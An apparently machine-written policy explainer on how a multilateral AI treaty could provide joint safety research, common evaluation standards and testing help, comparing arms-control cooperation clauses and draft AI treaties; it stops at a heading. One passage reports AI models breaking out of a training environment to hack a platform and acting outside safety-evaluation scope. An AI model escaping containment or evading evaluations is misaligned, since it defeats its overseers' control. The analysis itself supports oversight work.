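# Technical cooperation in a multilateral AI treaty: shared safety research, common standards and evaluation capacity

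## What technical cooperation in an AI treaty means, and what exists today

A multilateral AI treaty would be a written agreement under international law in which a group of states accept duties about how they build, test or use AI systems. Public debate about such a treaty tends to focus on restrictions, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model or a ban on certain uses. A treaty could also provide for technical cooperation, meaning scientific and engineering work that its members do or fund together. Members could run joint research on making AI systems safer, agree on common technical standards for testing them, and help governments with few resources run their own tests. No treaty yet does all of this for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Existing cooperation consists of voluntary declarations, two international scientific assessments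 and some joint testing by government institutes.

### What a treaty could provide

Technical safety research is work in computer science, engineering or mathematics that aims to make AI systems safer or their governance workable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives technical cooperation roughly the same scope. This research includes methods for detecting that a model is acting against its instructions, and hardware that lets an inspector confirm what a data centre is running. Treaty members could build one laboratory for this work, or divide the questions among national laboratories and share the results.

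A technical standard is a published specification of a product, a process or a test. It is usually voluntary until a law or treaty refers to it. A standard for testing an AI model might set how many attempts the model gets at each task, which software tools it may use and how the tester reports the score. If two institutes test the same model but set these details differently, their scores may not be comparable.

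Help with evaluation capacity is the least familiar of these ideas. An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what risks it poses. To run evaluations and repeat them for each new model, a government needs staff, computing power, access to the model, data, tools and lasting funds. Few governments have all of these. Foreign test results are only a partial substitute, because a government that reads only English-language results will not learn how a model behaves with its own citizens. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports the view of Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles.

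A limit on AI development forbids something, and a state complies by holding back. Other members can check compliance, which is called verification, through inspections or counts of specialised chips. A duty to cooperate instead requires a state to contribute people, money, data or access. A government that rejects every cap on AI can therefore still join a research programme or a standards body.

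Technical cooperation sometimes overlaps with verification and with setting limits on AI. Inspectors need tools, and rivals have sometimes developed them together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped progress on arms control agreements. Limits can also depend on common standards, because a rule that takes effect once a model passes some level of capability can't be applied until the members agree how to measure that level.

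### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" to mean acknowledging a shared view, or pursuing common goals independently and in parallel. "Collaboration" means pursuing the goals jointly, and "cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good ends, with no joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study how to test them. They acknowledge that scholars do not agree on what these words mean.

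Under this definition, signing a statement of good intentions counts as coordination, so states said to "cooperate on AI safety" may have shared laboratory work for years or only signed a statement at a summit.

### What makes a duty binding

Firm wording alone does not make a promise legally binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty about treaties, covers written agreements between states that are governed by international law. Typically, negotiators settle a text, governments sign it, and each state then formally consents, most often by ratifying it after its parliament approves. The treaty enters into force once enough states have consented. Each party must then carry it out in good faith and cannot cite its own domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

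A declaration skips these steps. Leaders announce what they intend to do, and a later government can abandon those plans without breaking the law, though its reputation may suffer. A document's title does not settle whether it is legally binding, however. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement, because the three had set down commitments in them.

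A treaty can be binding without being enforceable. Many treaties give no court power over disputes, and a legal duty to "promote cooperation" leaves a state a great deal of discretion. Treaties also bind states, not companies, so states have to write a duty on AI developers into national law before a regulator can enforce it. This matters because private firms build most frontier AI systems.

### Why states would cooperate

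The most common argument for technical cooperation is that AI's risks cross borders. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Events that summer gave the argument some support. In July a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot have also acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations, as Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can fix such problems in the other country's laboratories. Whether shared research would lower the risk depends on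 what developers do with the results.

States can also share costs that are too high for any one of them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station, which drew on the abilities of the American and Russian space agencies, and ITER, a fusion energy project that rival powers fund together. ITER is an awkward precedent because, by the same account, it is nine years behind schedule and private fusion start-ups are on track to overtake it. A joint AI laboratory with similar delays would be studying models that companies had already replaced.

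A related reason to cooperate is to avoid duplicated work. If a dozen institutes each design a test for the same hazard, they pay for the design a dozen times. This argument rests more on reasoning than on measured savings, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others. Institutes can save money by sharing the software that runs a test, with little downside, but if only one institute runs the test, there is no independent repeat to catch a mistake.

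Bucknall and colleagues add two motives for cooperation that apply even between adversaries. First, a state that leads in a technology may share part of it because it benefits when its rival is safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons, but much AI safety work may be impossible to share without similar disclosures. Second, states cooperate to avoid misreading each other. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed its members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory.

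Technical cooperation appeals to poorer states for a different reason. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. She told Goldberg in an interview that some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them access to the technology, and feared a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She now sees more consensus on AI safety. Help with evaluation can partly address that suspicion because it gives those governments something of their own in return for joining.

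### Summit declarations and scientific assessments

The present arrangements began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that many AI risks are international and call for international cooperation. The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced a ministerial statement, voluntary safety commitments from companies, and a plan for what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that test models together. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement.

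The United States rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. When the declaration was released, 86 countries had signed it, including the United States and China, and it contained no concrete commitments to regulate, according to eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* records that the count later reached 91 countries and international organisations, and that the declaration was described as voluntary and non-binding. The day before the release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Aletihad (2026) reports both his remark and the American signature, which together suggest that the declaration required little of its signatories.

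Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contribute to it, and some 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD have nominated advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and another in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. No government has to accept its findings. Treaty negotiators could use it as a common factual starting point, which they would otherwise have to argue out themselves.

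The United Nations has a parallel structure. In August 2025 a General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments and other interested parties. The panel's task is to assess evidence without prescribing policy. Bengio co-chairs it, so he has a leading role in both assessments. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to its work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. The resolution does not require any state to share research, adopt a standard or pay for another country's testing.

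### The declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's high-level week, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement by 22 leaders. The full text and names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories are the President of the European Commission and the leaders of 20 states, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, though some press reports speak of 22 countries. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

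The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They call on governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also urge UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. These proposals cover common standards and evaluation capacity, but they include joint safety research only if "scientific capacity" is read broadly.

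InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause in development, and that Stubb personally prefers a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no threshold, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not joined at launch.

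France and Britain did sign a more detailed text seven weeks later, at a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces it in full. In it, policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and evaluation tools. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. They also commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, and recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They leave for later study whether a new cooperation mechanism would help with this. The text contains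 no deadline, budget or secretariat.

The Dutch list includes nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, instead counts six countries and ten companies, and Macron later spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Macron has since argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles. That would give companies a reason to comply, but it would require domestic or European law.

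| Declaration | Governments behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | signed | signed |
| Seoul ministerial, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | signed | did not sign |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | about 60 countries | did not sign | signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries at release | signed | signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | did not sign | did not sign |
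| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries on the Dutch list | did not sign | did not sign |

None of these six texts is legally binding. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, but the two leading AI powers have signed the same text only when it committed them to very little, and neither signed the two declarations that cover independent evaluation in the most detail.

### Whether treaty negotiations have begun

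No negotiations on a general treaty on frontier AI appear to have started by early December 2026. The nearest binding instrument is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024. The United States and China have their own dialogue outside the UN.

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention sets general duties and institutions and leaves the details to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a pause and would rather have institutions that can set safeguards and standards.

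Guterres made a similar request in November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him calling on states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would cover coordinated testing, standards and independent evaluation of frontier models. He also proposed a Global AI Capacity Development Fund so that countries could test systems in local conditions. He wants the framework in place by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. That timeline looks optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country wants no part in any "globalist scheme"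 for controlling AI.

The UN has come closer to treaty talks on autonomous weapons than on any other AI subject, but progress has been slow. Discussions began in Geneva in 2014. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument at a review conference in November. If *UN จัดการเจรจาอาวุธ AI เจรจากรอบเวลา 2 ปีสู่กฎหมายผูกพัน*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, is right, the conference instead opened a two-year process that may or may not end in binding law. A treaty on technical cooperation might move faster, because safety testing involves military secrecy less directly than weapons do. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights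 group, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed, and that the European Union and the United States could hold developers to account now under existing laws.

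## How treaty clauses oblige states to cooperate

A cooperation article can be legally binding and still require almost nothing of a state. How much it requires depends on whether it specifies what the state must hand over, who receives it, by what date, and who checks. Three arms control treaties have had cooperation articles for decades, and their members have argued about the wording for most of that time. Several draft AI treaties are modeled on those treaties, so these arguments are a fair guide to the problems an AI treaty would face.

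### From "facilitate" to a body with a budget

The weakest common clause is a promise to "facilitate" exchange, with no quantity, recipient or date specified. A state that lets its scientists attend one conference a year and refuses everything else can claim to have facilitated exchange, and critics have no agreed measure by which to dispute the claim. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "in a position to do so" weaken the promise further because they let the state that owes the duty decide when it applies.

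A duty to report specified information is stronger than a general duty to cooperate. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state that has an accident likely to send dangerous radiation across a border must promptly tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. If it stays silent, those countries can call that a breach without first debating what the words mean. But a state can report on time and still disclose very little.

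The strongest clauses add an institution that receives requests, a budget that members must fund, and a regular review. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, set up a fund of this kind. Poorer states can apply to such an institution for help. If its money comes from assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed formula, anyone can see who has not paid.

Identifying a breach matters legally as well as politically. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties suspend a treaty in response to another party's serious breach, but they first have to show that the breach occurred.

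### The cooperation articles of the three weapons treaties

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Article IV is part of what the other members received in return. Its first paragraph protects their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided they respect the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. Its second commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop those uses, with consideration for poorer regions. The article does not list equipment, set a sum of money or provide a procedure for a state that thinks it has received too little.

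Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) repeats the formula almost word for word for biological agents and toxins. It adds that parties must carry out the convention without hampering each other's economic and technological development. The BWC has no implementing organisation comparable to the nuclear or chemical ones. A small support unit in Geneva keeps a database of offers and requests for help, but states are not required to use it.

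The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in 1997, has its own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article XI again promises the fullest possible exchange, this time of chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes. It goes further than the older treaties by barring parties from keeping trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention, and by requiring them to review their national rules on the chemical trade to bring them into line with it. Each state conducts its own review, with no deadline.

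Article X of the CWC is the most useful model because its clauses range from weak to strong. It covers protection against chemical weapons, such as detectors, masks and antidotes. One paragraph contains the familiar promise to facilitate exchange. Another requires each party to report to the OPCW every year on its national protection programme. A third requires each party to help in at least one of three ways: paying into a voluntary fund, agreeing with the OPCW to supply aid on demand, or declaring what aid it could offer in an emergency.

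The article also sets deadlines for emergencies, which make it easy to check whether the OPCW has complied. When a party asks for help after a chemical attack, the OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally report within 72. The Executive Council must then meet within 24 hours and decide on further aid within another 24.

Precise wording has not produced full compliance. The OPCW reports each year how many states have submitted their annual information and chosen a form of assistance, and the totals have fallen short of its 193 members. That shortfall can at least be measured, whereas nobody can produce an equivalent figure for the BWC's promise of exchange.

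### Whether "fullest possible exchange" overrides export controls

Supplier states have controlled exports of sensitive nuclear, chemical and biological goods for as long as these treaties have existed. They coordinate these controls through two informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, and the Australia Group formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran.

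Many developing countries, often speaking through the Non-Aligned Movement, object to these groups. They argue that a state which has given up a weapon and honored that commitment is entitled to buy the related peaceful technology, and that a group of suppliers has no authority to refuse. Their best textual argument comes from the CWC, whose ban on incompatible restrictions expressly includes restrictions "in any international agreements". That phrase almost certainly refers to arrangements like these.

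Supplier states reply that the articles of a treaty have to be read together. Article III of the BWC forbids a party to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them, and a government can't honour that ban without checking what its companies export. The NPT expressly makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy subject to its weapons bans. On this reading, the word "possible" limits the exchange to what a supplier can safely send.

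Both sides accept that some refusals are lawful. The main dispute is over who decides whether a particular buyer can be trusted. None of the three treaties gives a treaty body the power to rule on refused sales, so the seller decides.

In practice, suppliers have mostly prevailed. In 1992 the Australia Group's members promised to review their controls, with the aim of lifting them for CWC parties in full compliance, but the group still operates. India, once a critic, joined it in 2018. Membership of the NPT has been neither enough to secure access to nuclear technology nor necessary for it. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran, a party to the treaty, to suspend uranium enrichment even though Iran invoked its Article IV right. Two years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group opened civil nuclear trade to India, which has never joined the NPT.

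The dispute has also held up attempts to strengthen the BWC. The United States rejected a draft protocol to the convention in 2001, objecting, among other things, that it could damage export controls. In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose tasks included a mechanism for cooperation under Article X, but by the end of 2024 they had not agreed on one. No international court has ruled on what the phrase requires.

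Developing countries have received some help under these articles, much of it in the nuclear field through the International Atomic Energy Agency's voluntary aid fund, but they have not obtained a right to buy technology. If AI negotiators copied "fullest possible exchange" into a treaty, they should expect the same outcome for chips, model access and test data, unless they also specified who may refuse a request, on what grounds and how quickly.

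### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024 is the only AI treaty that governments have negotiated and signed so far. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In mid-2025, most of a year after it opened for signature, it had more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps the current count.

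Under Article 25, the parties "shall co-operate" in achieving the convention's purpose and must exchange, "as appropriate", relevant and useful information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They are only encouraged to help states outside the convention. Article 25 is close to the weak end of the scale because each party judges for itself what is relevant, useful and appropriate. A separate, firmer article requires each party to report on how it is applying the convention within two years of joining and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties meets to discuss implementation.

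The exemptions cover much of what matters for frontier AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence falls outside it. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the duty to exchange information still applies to such research, and Article 25 mentions risks that have arisen "in research contexts". A government that learned of a dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model could therefore have a duty to tell the other parties, though only "as appropriate" and probably not if it classed the matter as national security.

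The convention creates no joint research programme, common test method or fund for evaluation.

### What the draft AI treaties would require

Researchers and advocacy groups have written several proposals for a treaty on frontier AI, none of which has official standing. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafts a short treaty that bans AI systems above a set amount of training computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose limits on both computation and research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related online text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone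 Dies*, gives ordinary members more say.

The other two proposals are outlines. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests a general convention with up to nine protocols, starting with one on safety. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of AI safety institutes should oversee audits of models, security and company governance above a computing threshold, with the power to pause development. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

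**Shared research.** Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose the largest commitment, an international laboratory that would do safety research "on behalf of the global community" and be the only place allowed to train models too risky for companies but still tolerable under strict control. They don't say who would pay for it or what national laboratories would have to contribute. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would create a similar joint laboratory to work on safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

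In Miotti's draft, the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency to study how to control very powerful systems. A state could attend meetings for years without breaking that promise. The duty to share information is firmer. Each party must report evidence of dangerous AI development, insights about dangerous capabilities and suspected violations. However, the draft sets no deadline or format for these reports, so an outsider could tell if a party reported nothing but would struggle to prove that a report was late or incomplete.

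The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues creates a strong Coalition Technical Body but gives it little safety research to do. The body would lead work on better ways to monitor chips, and the parties would have to support this work, with the details left to an annex. The treaty's articles on the budget, training limits, restricted research and evaluations do not require parties to fund or share alignment research. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft does mention alignment and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but only as research that members may support through voluntary contributions.

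This gap is odd because Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of success. The agreement would then depend on research that those articles do not oblige anyone to carry out.

**Common standards.** Two drafts can set the same numerical limit but measure it differently. Miotti and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both limit a training run to a total of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Miotti defines an operation at 32-bit precision. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Developers train models at several levels of precision, so the same run could exceed one limit but not the other.

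On testing, Miotti leaves each state to regulate developers below the ceiling and gives third-party audits as one example of a safeguard. Each member could therefore end up with a different audit method. Scher and colleagues would instead have their technical body choose the evaluation methods, run the tests itself and keep a list of approved training techniques. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an agency that would write common licensing standards and accredit national bodies to apply them. States would have to enforce those standards at home.

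Scholefield and colleagues discuss several possible sources of standards, including existing international standards bodies and the safety institutes. They also think the institutes would probably need to accept each other's evaluation results, because an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country. Their review also gives a serious warning about giving audits legal weight. The UK's institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a treaty that made permission to continue depend on passing a test would rely on the test for more than the testers say it can show.

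The proposals offer little help to poorer states. Miotti's draft has an article on sharing AI's benefits, in which the parties undertake to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures" for global distribution, but it provides no fund and no help with evaluation. Scher and colleagues would have the members of their Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay the regular budget. A poorer member would pay nothing towards it but would have little access to the technical work. The technical body "may" give members a summary of test results, and members would not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. The draft's firmest duty to share requires the body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, the two countries that need help least.

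The arrangement in the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft is in some ways worse for a poor country. All members would help pay for enforcement through mandatory contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's, but training, test facilities and other capacity-building would depend on donations.

The proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues comes closest to offering a service that a government could demand. Their agency would license and audit AI developers directly in countries that had no accredited body of their own. The country might still be no better able to run the audits itself. A possible separate protocol on access to AI tools, capacity and skills could fill that gap if states negotiated it. Scholefield and colleagues cite another suggestion, regional safety institutes for states that lack the expertise or resources to audit models.

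### Sharing safety work when some research is forbidden

Even under a cap on computing power, researchers can find ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed cap would allow models that would need 27 times as much computation today. Their draft therefore also bans some research. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, or help others collaborate on it.

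Safety research can fall under such a ban. A method for inspecting a model's reasoning might also help developers train it more efficiently. Researchers call this a capability externality, a gain in general ability that is a side effect of safety research. Scher and colleagues restrict training improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation required. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would restrict far more safety work, because it covers any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient.

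Evaluators need elicitation techniques, which draw the best performance out of a model, because a test that uses weak techniques can miss a dangerous ability. But Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model much more capable on some tasks. Sharing that method would help testers, but it would also help users who wanted to get around the cap. The online draft leaves prompting out of its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, so its main research ban would probably not cover prompting. The commentary in the later draft extends the ban to algorithms for running models, so it is less clear whether that version covers prompting.

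Under both drafts, a Research Controls division with a representative from each party would sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. It would also answer questions from scientists and governments. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the boundary between the two categories, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto the change.

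There is a rule and a body, but no procedure designed for sharing research. The articles on research set no deadline for answering a scientist's question, leave open whether the work may circulate in the meantime, and do not require anyone to distribute findings that the division has cleared. By contrast, the online draft sets a time limit for some training runs, which count as approved if the agency has not responded or asked for more time within 30 days.

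Cautious officials would withhold permitted work, because withholding it doesn't break the agreement, while sharing forbidden work clearly does. The BWC has a similar imbalance between its firm ban on helping anyone make weapons and its weaker promise to exchange peaceful technology.

A treaty could list types of safety work that parties must share unless a reviewer objects by a fixed date. According to Scher and colleagues, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did the opposite, making broad categories of nuclear information secret from the start until a commission chose to release them. Secrecy by default keeps dangerous findings from spreading, and it would suit an AI treaty whose members feared leaks more than they wanted joint research.

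Under either default, review could also spread the findings it is meant to contain. Governments would have to make monitored research available to the Research Controls division, where every party has a representative, so the details could reach every party unless only a small, cleared group saw them.

### What a withdrawing state keeps

Most treaties let states leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that withdrawal clauses protect sovereignty and so make states more willing to join. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention generally rules out unilateral withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

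| Agreement or proposal | Notice before leaving | What the leaver must surrender |
|---|---|---|
| NPT and BWC | three months | nothing specified |
| CWC | 90 days | nothing specified |
| Miotti | six months | nothing specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or their use |
| Finke (recommended period) | four months | not part of the recommendation |

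Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a rival outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre. That is a sensible test for a cap on AI development, because members would want time to respond. It is less useful for cooperation, because a departing state remains a member during the notice period and may go on receiving research and test results. The withdrawal article by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to cooperate in removing or disabling its chips, but does not cut off its access to shared information during the 12-month notice period. If that state were China or the United States, the technical body would apparently have to keep sending it everything.

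Shared knowledge can't be taken back when a state leaves the treaty, whereas chips can be removed or switched off. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal does not undo rights and legal situations that already exist. A former member would keep the papers it had lawfully received, and its scientists would keep their training. Private test questions are a particular worry because a former member could pass them to its own developers, who could train models to do well on them. A promise of confidentiality might also end with membership unless the treaty expressly extended it.

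The nuclear field offers a partial precedent for recovering shared technology from a state that leaves a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but disputing it did not recover any technology. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve the right in their export contracts to demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if a buyer left the treaty. AI negotiators could do the same for loaned computing power and model access. The only reliable protection for research results is for members to decide, before sharing them, whether they could accept a former partner having them.

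### An illustrative clause in weak and strong form

The two versions below are illustrations, not text from any treaty or draft. Both concern the results of safety evaluations.

*Weak form:*

> The Parties undertake to facilitate, as appropriate, the exchange of information on the safety of frontier AI systems, with due regard to the needs of developing countries.

*Strong form:*

> (1) Within 60 days of completing an evaluation listed in Annex A, each Party shall send the Secretariat the results, the version of the test, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the computing power used. (2) The Secretariat shall send this material to all Parties within 10 days. A Party may withhold an item only on a ground listed in Annex B and must state that ground in writing. A Review Panel of cleared experts shall rule on the claim within 30 days. (3) A Party that lacks the means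 to run an evaluation in Annex A may ask the Secretariat for staff, computing power or training. The Secretariat shall answer within 60 days and pay for approved help from assessed contributions. (4) Each year the Secretariat shall publish a list of late reports, unpaid contributions and unanswered requests. (5) A Party that gives notice of withdrawal shall receive no further confidential material. Its duty to protect material already received shall continue after it leaves.

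A government could satisfy the weak version with an occasional press release. Under the strong version, the other parties could use the Secretariat's records to identify a breach, although they would still have to judge whether a report filed on time was honest. Fewer governments would sign the strong version. The ground for withholding in Annex B would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, since a broad exception for national security would give governments back most of the discretion that the deadlines had removed.

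## Which safety research rivals can share, and what each kind gives away

Negotiators can write a narrow exception for national security only if they know which safety research is dangerous to share, and why. They can't learn this from the usual checks on scientific exchange. A university planning a project with a foreign partner checks whether the partner is on a sanctions list, whether it has military links and whether any of the equipment needs an export licence. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks consider the technology itself. To fill this gap for AI safety, they propose a framework of four risks and use it to grade four areas of research.

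American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI research more than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and kept that place until at least 2022, the last year with full data. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign author. The two governments have also collaborated far less than their scientists.

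### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Joint safety research may, as a side effect, advance the world's most capable AI systems. These capability externalities arise in two ways. Some research improves safety and capability together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer, which makes it less likely to give dangerous advice and better at following instructions. Other research adds no new ability but removes an obstacle to using one. A developer that learns how to stop its model from leaking patients' records can sell the model to hospitals. Bucknall and colleagues add that a state might sometimes have reason to avoid such research altogether, even without partners.

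A leading state also worries that its rival will gain more than it does. If a joint project saves both sides six months of work, the gap between them stays the same. If the leader already knew most of what the project found, the follower gains more and the gap shrinks. The follower may also benefit from skills or computing power that the leader lent for the project. Even afterwards, it can be hard to say who gained more. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced the whole field. Ventures of this kind helped the technology industry both in China and elsewhere.

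The third risk is revealing secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail, and a government will not want to describe its weak points to a rival.

Finally, a partner may use the project itself to do harm. It could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will run, or divert shared computing power to another purpose.

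### The ratings, and how much weight they can bear

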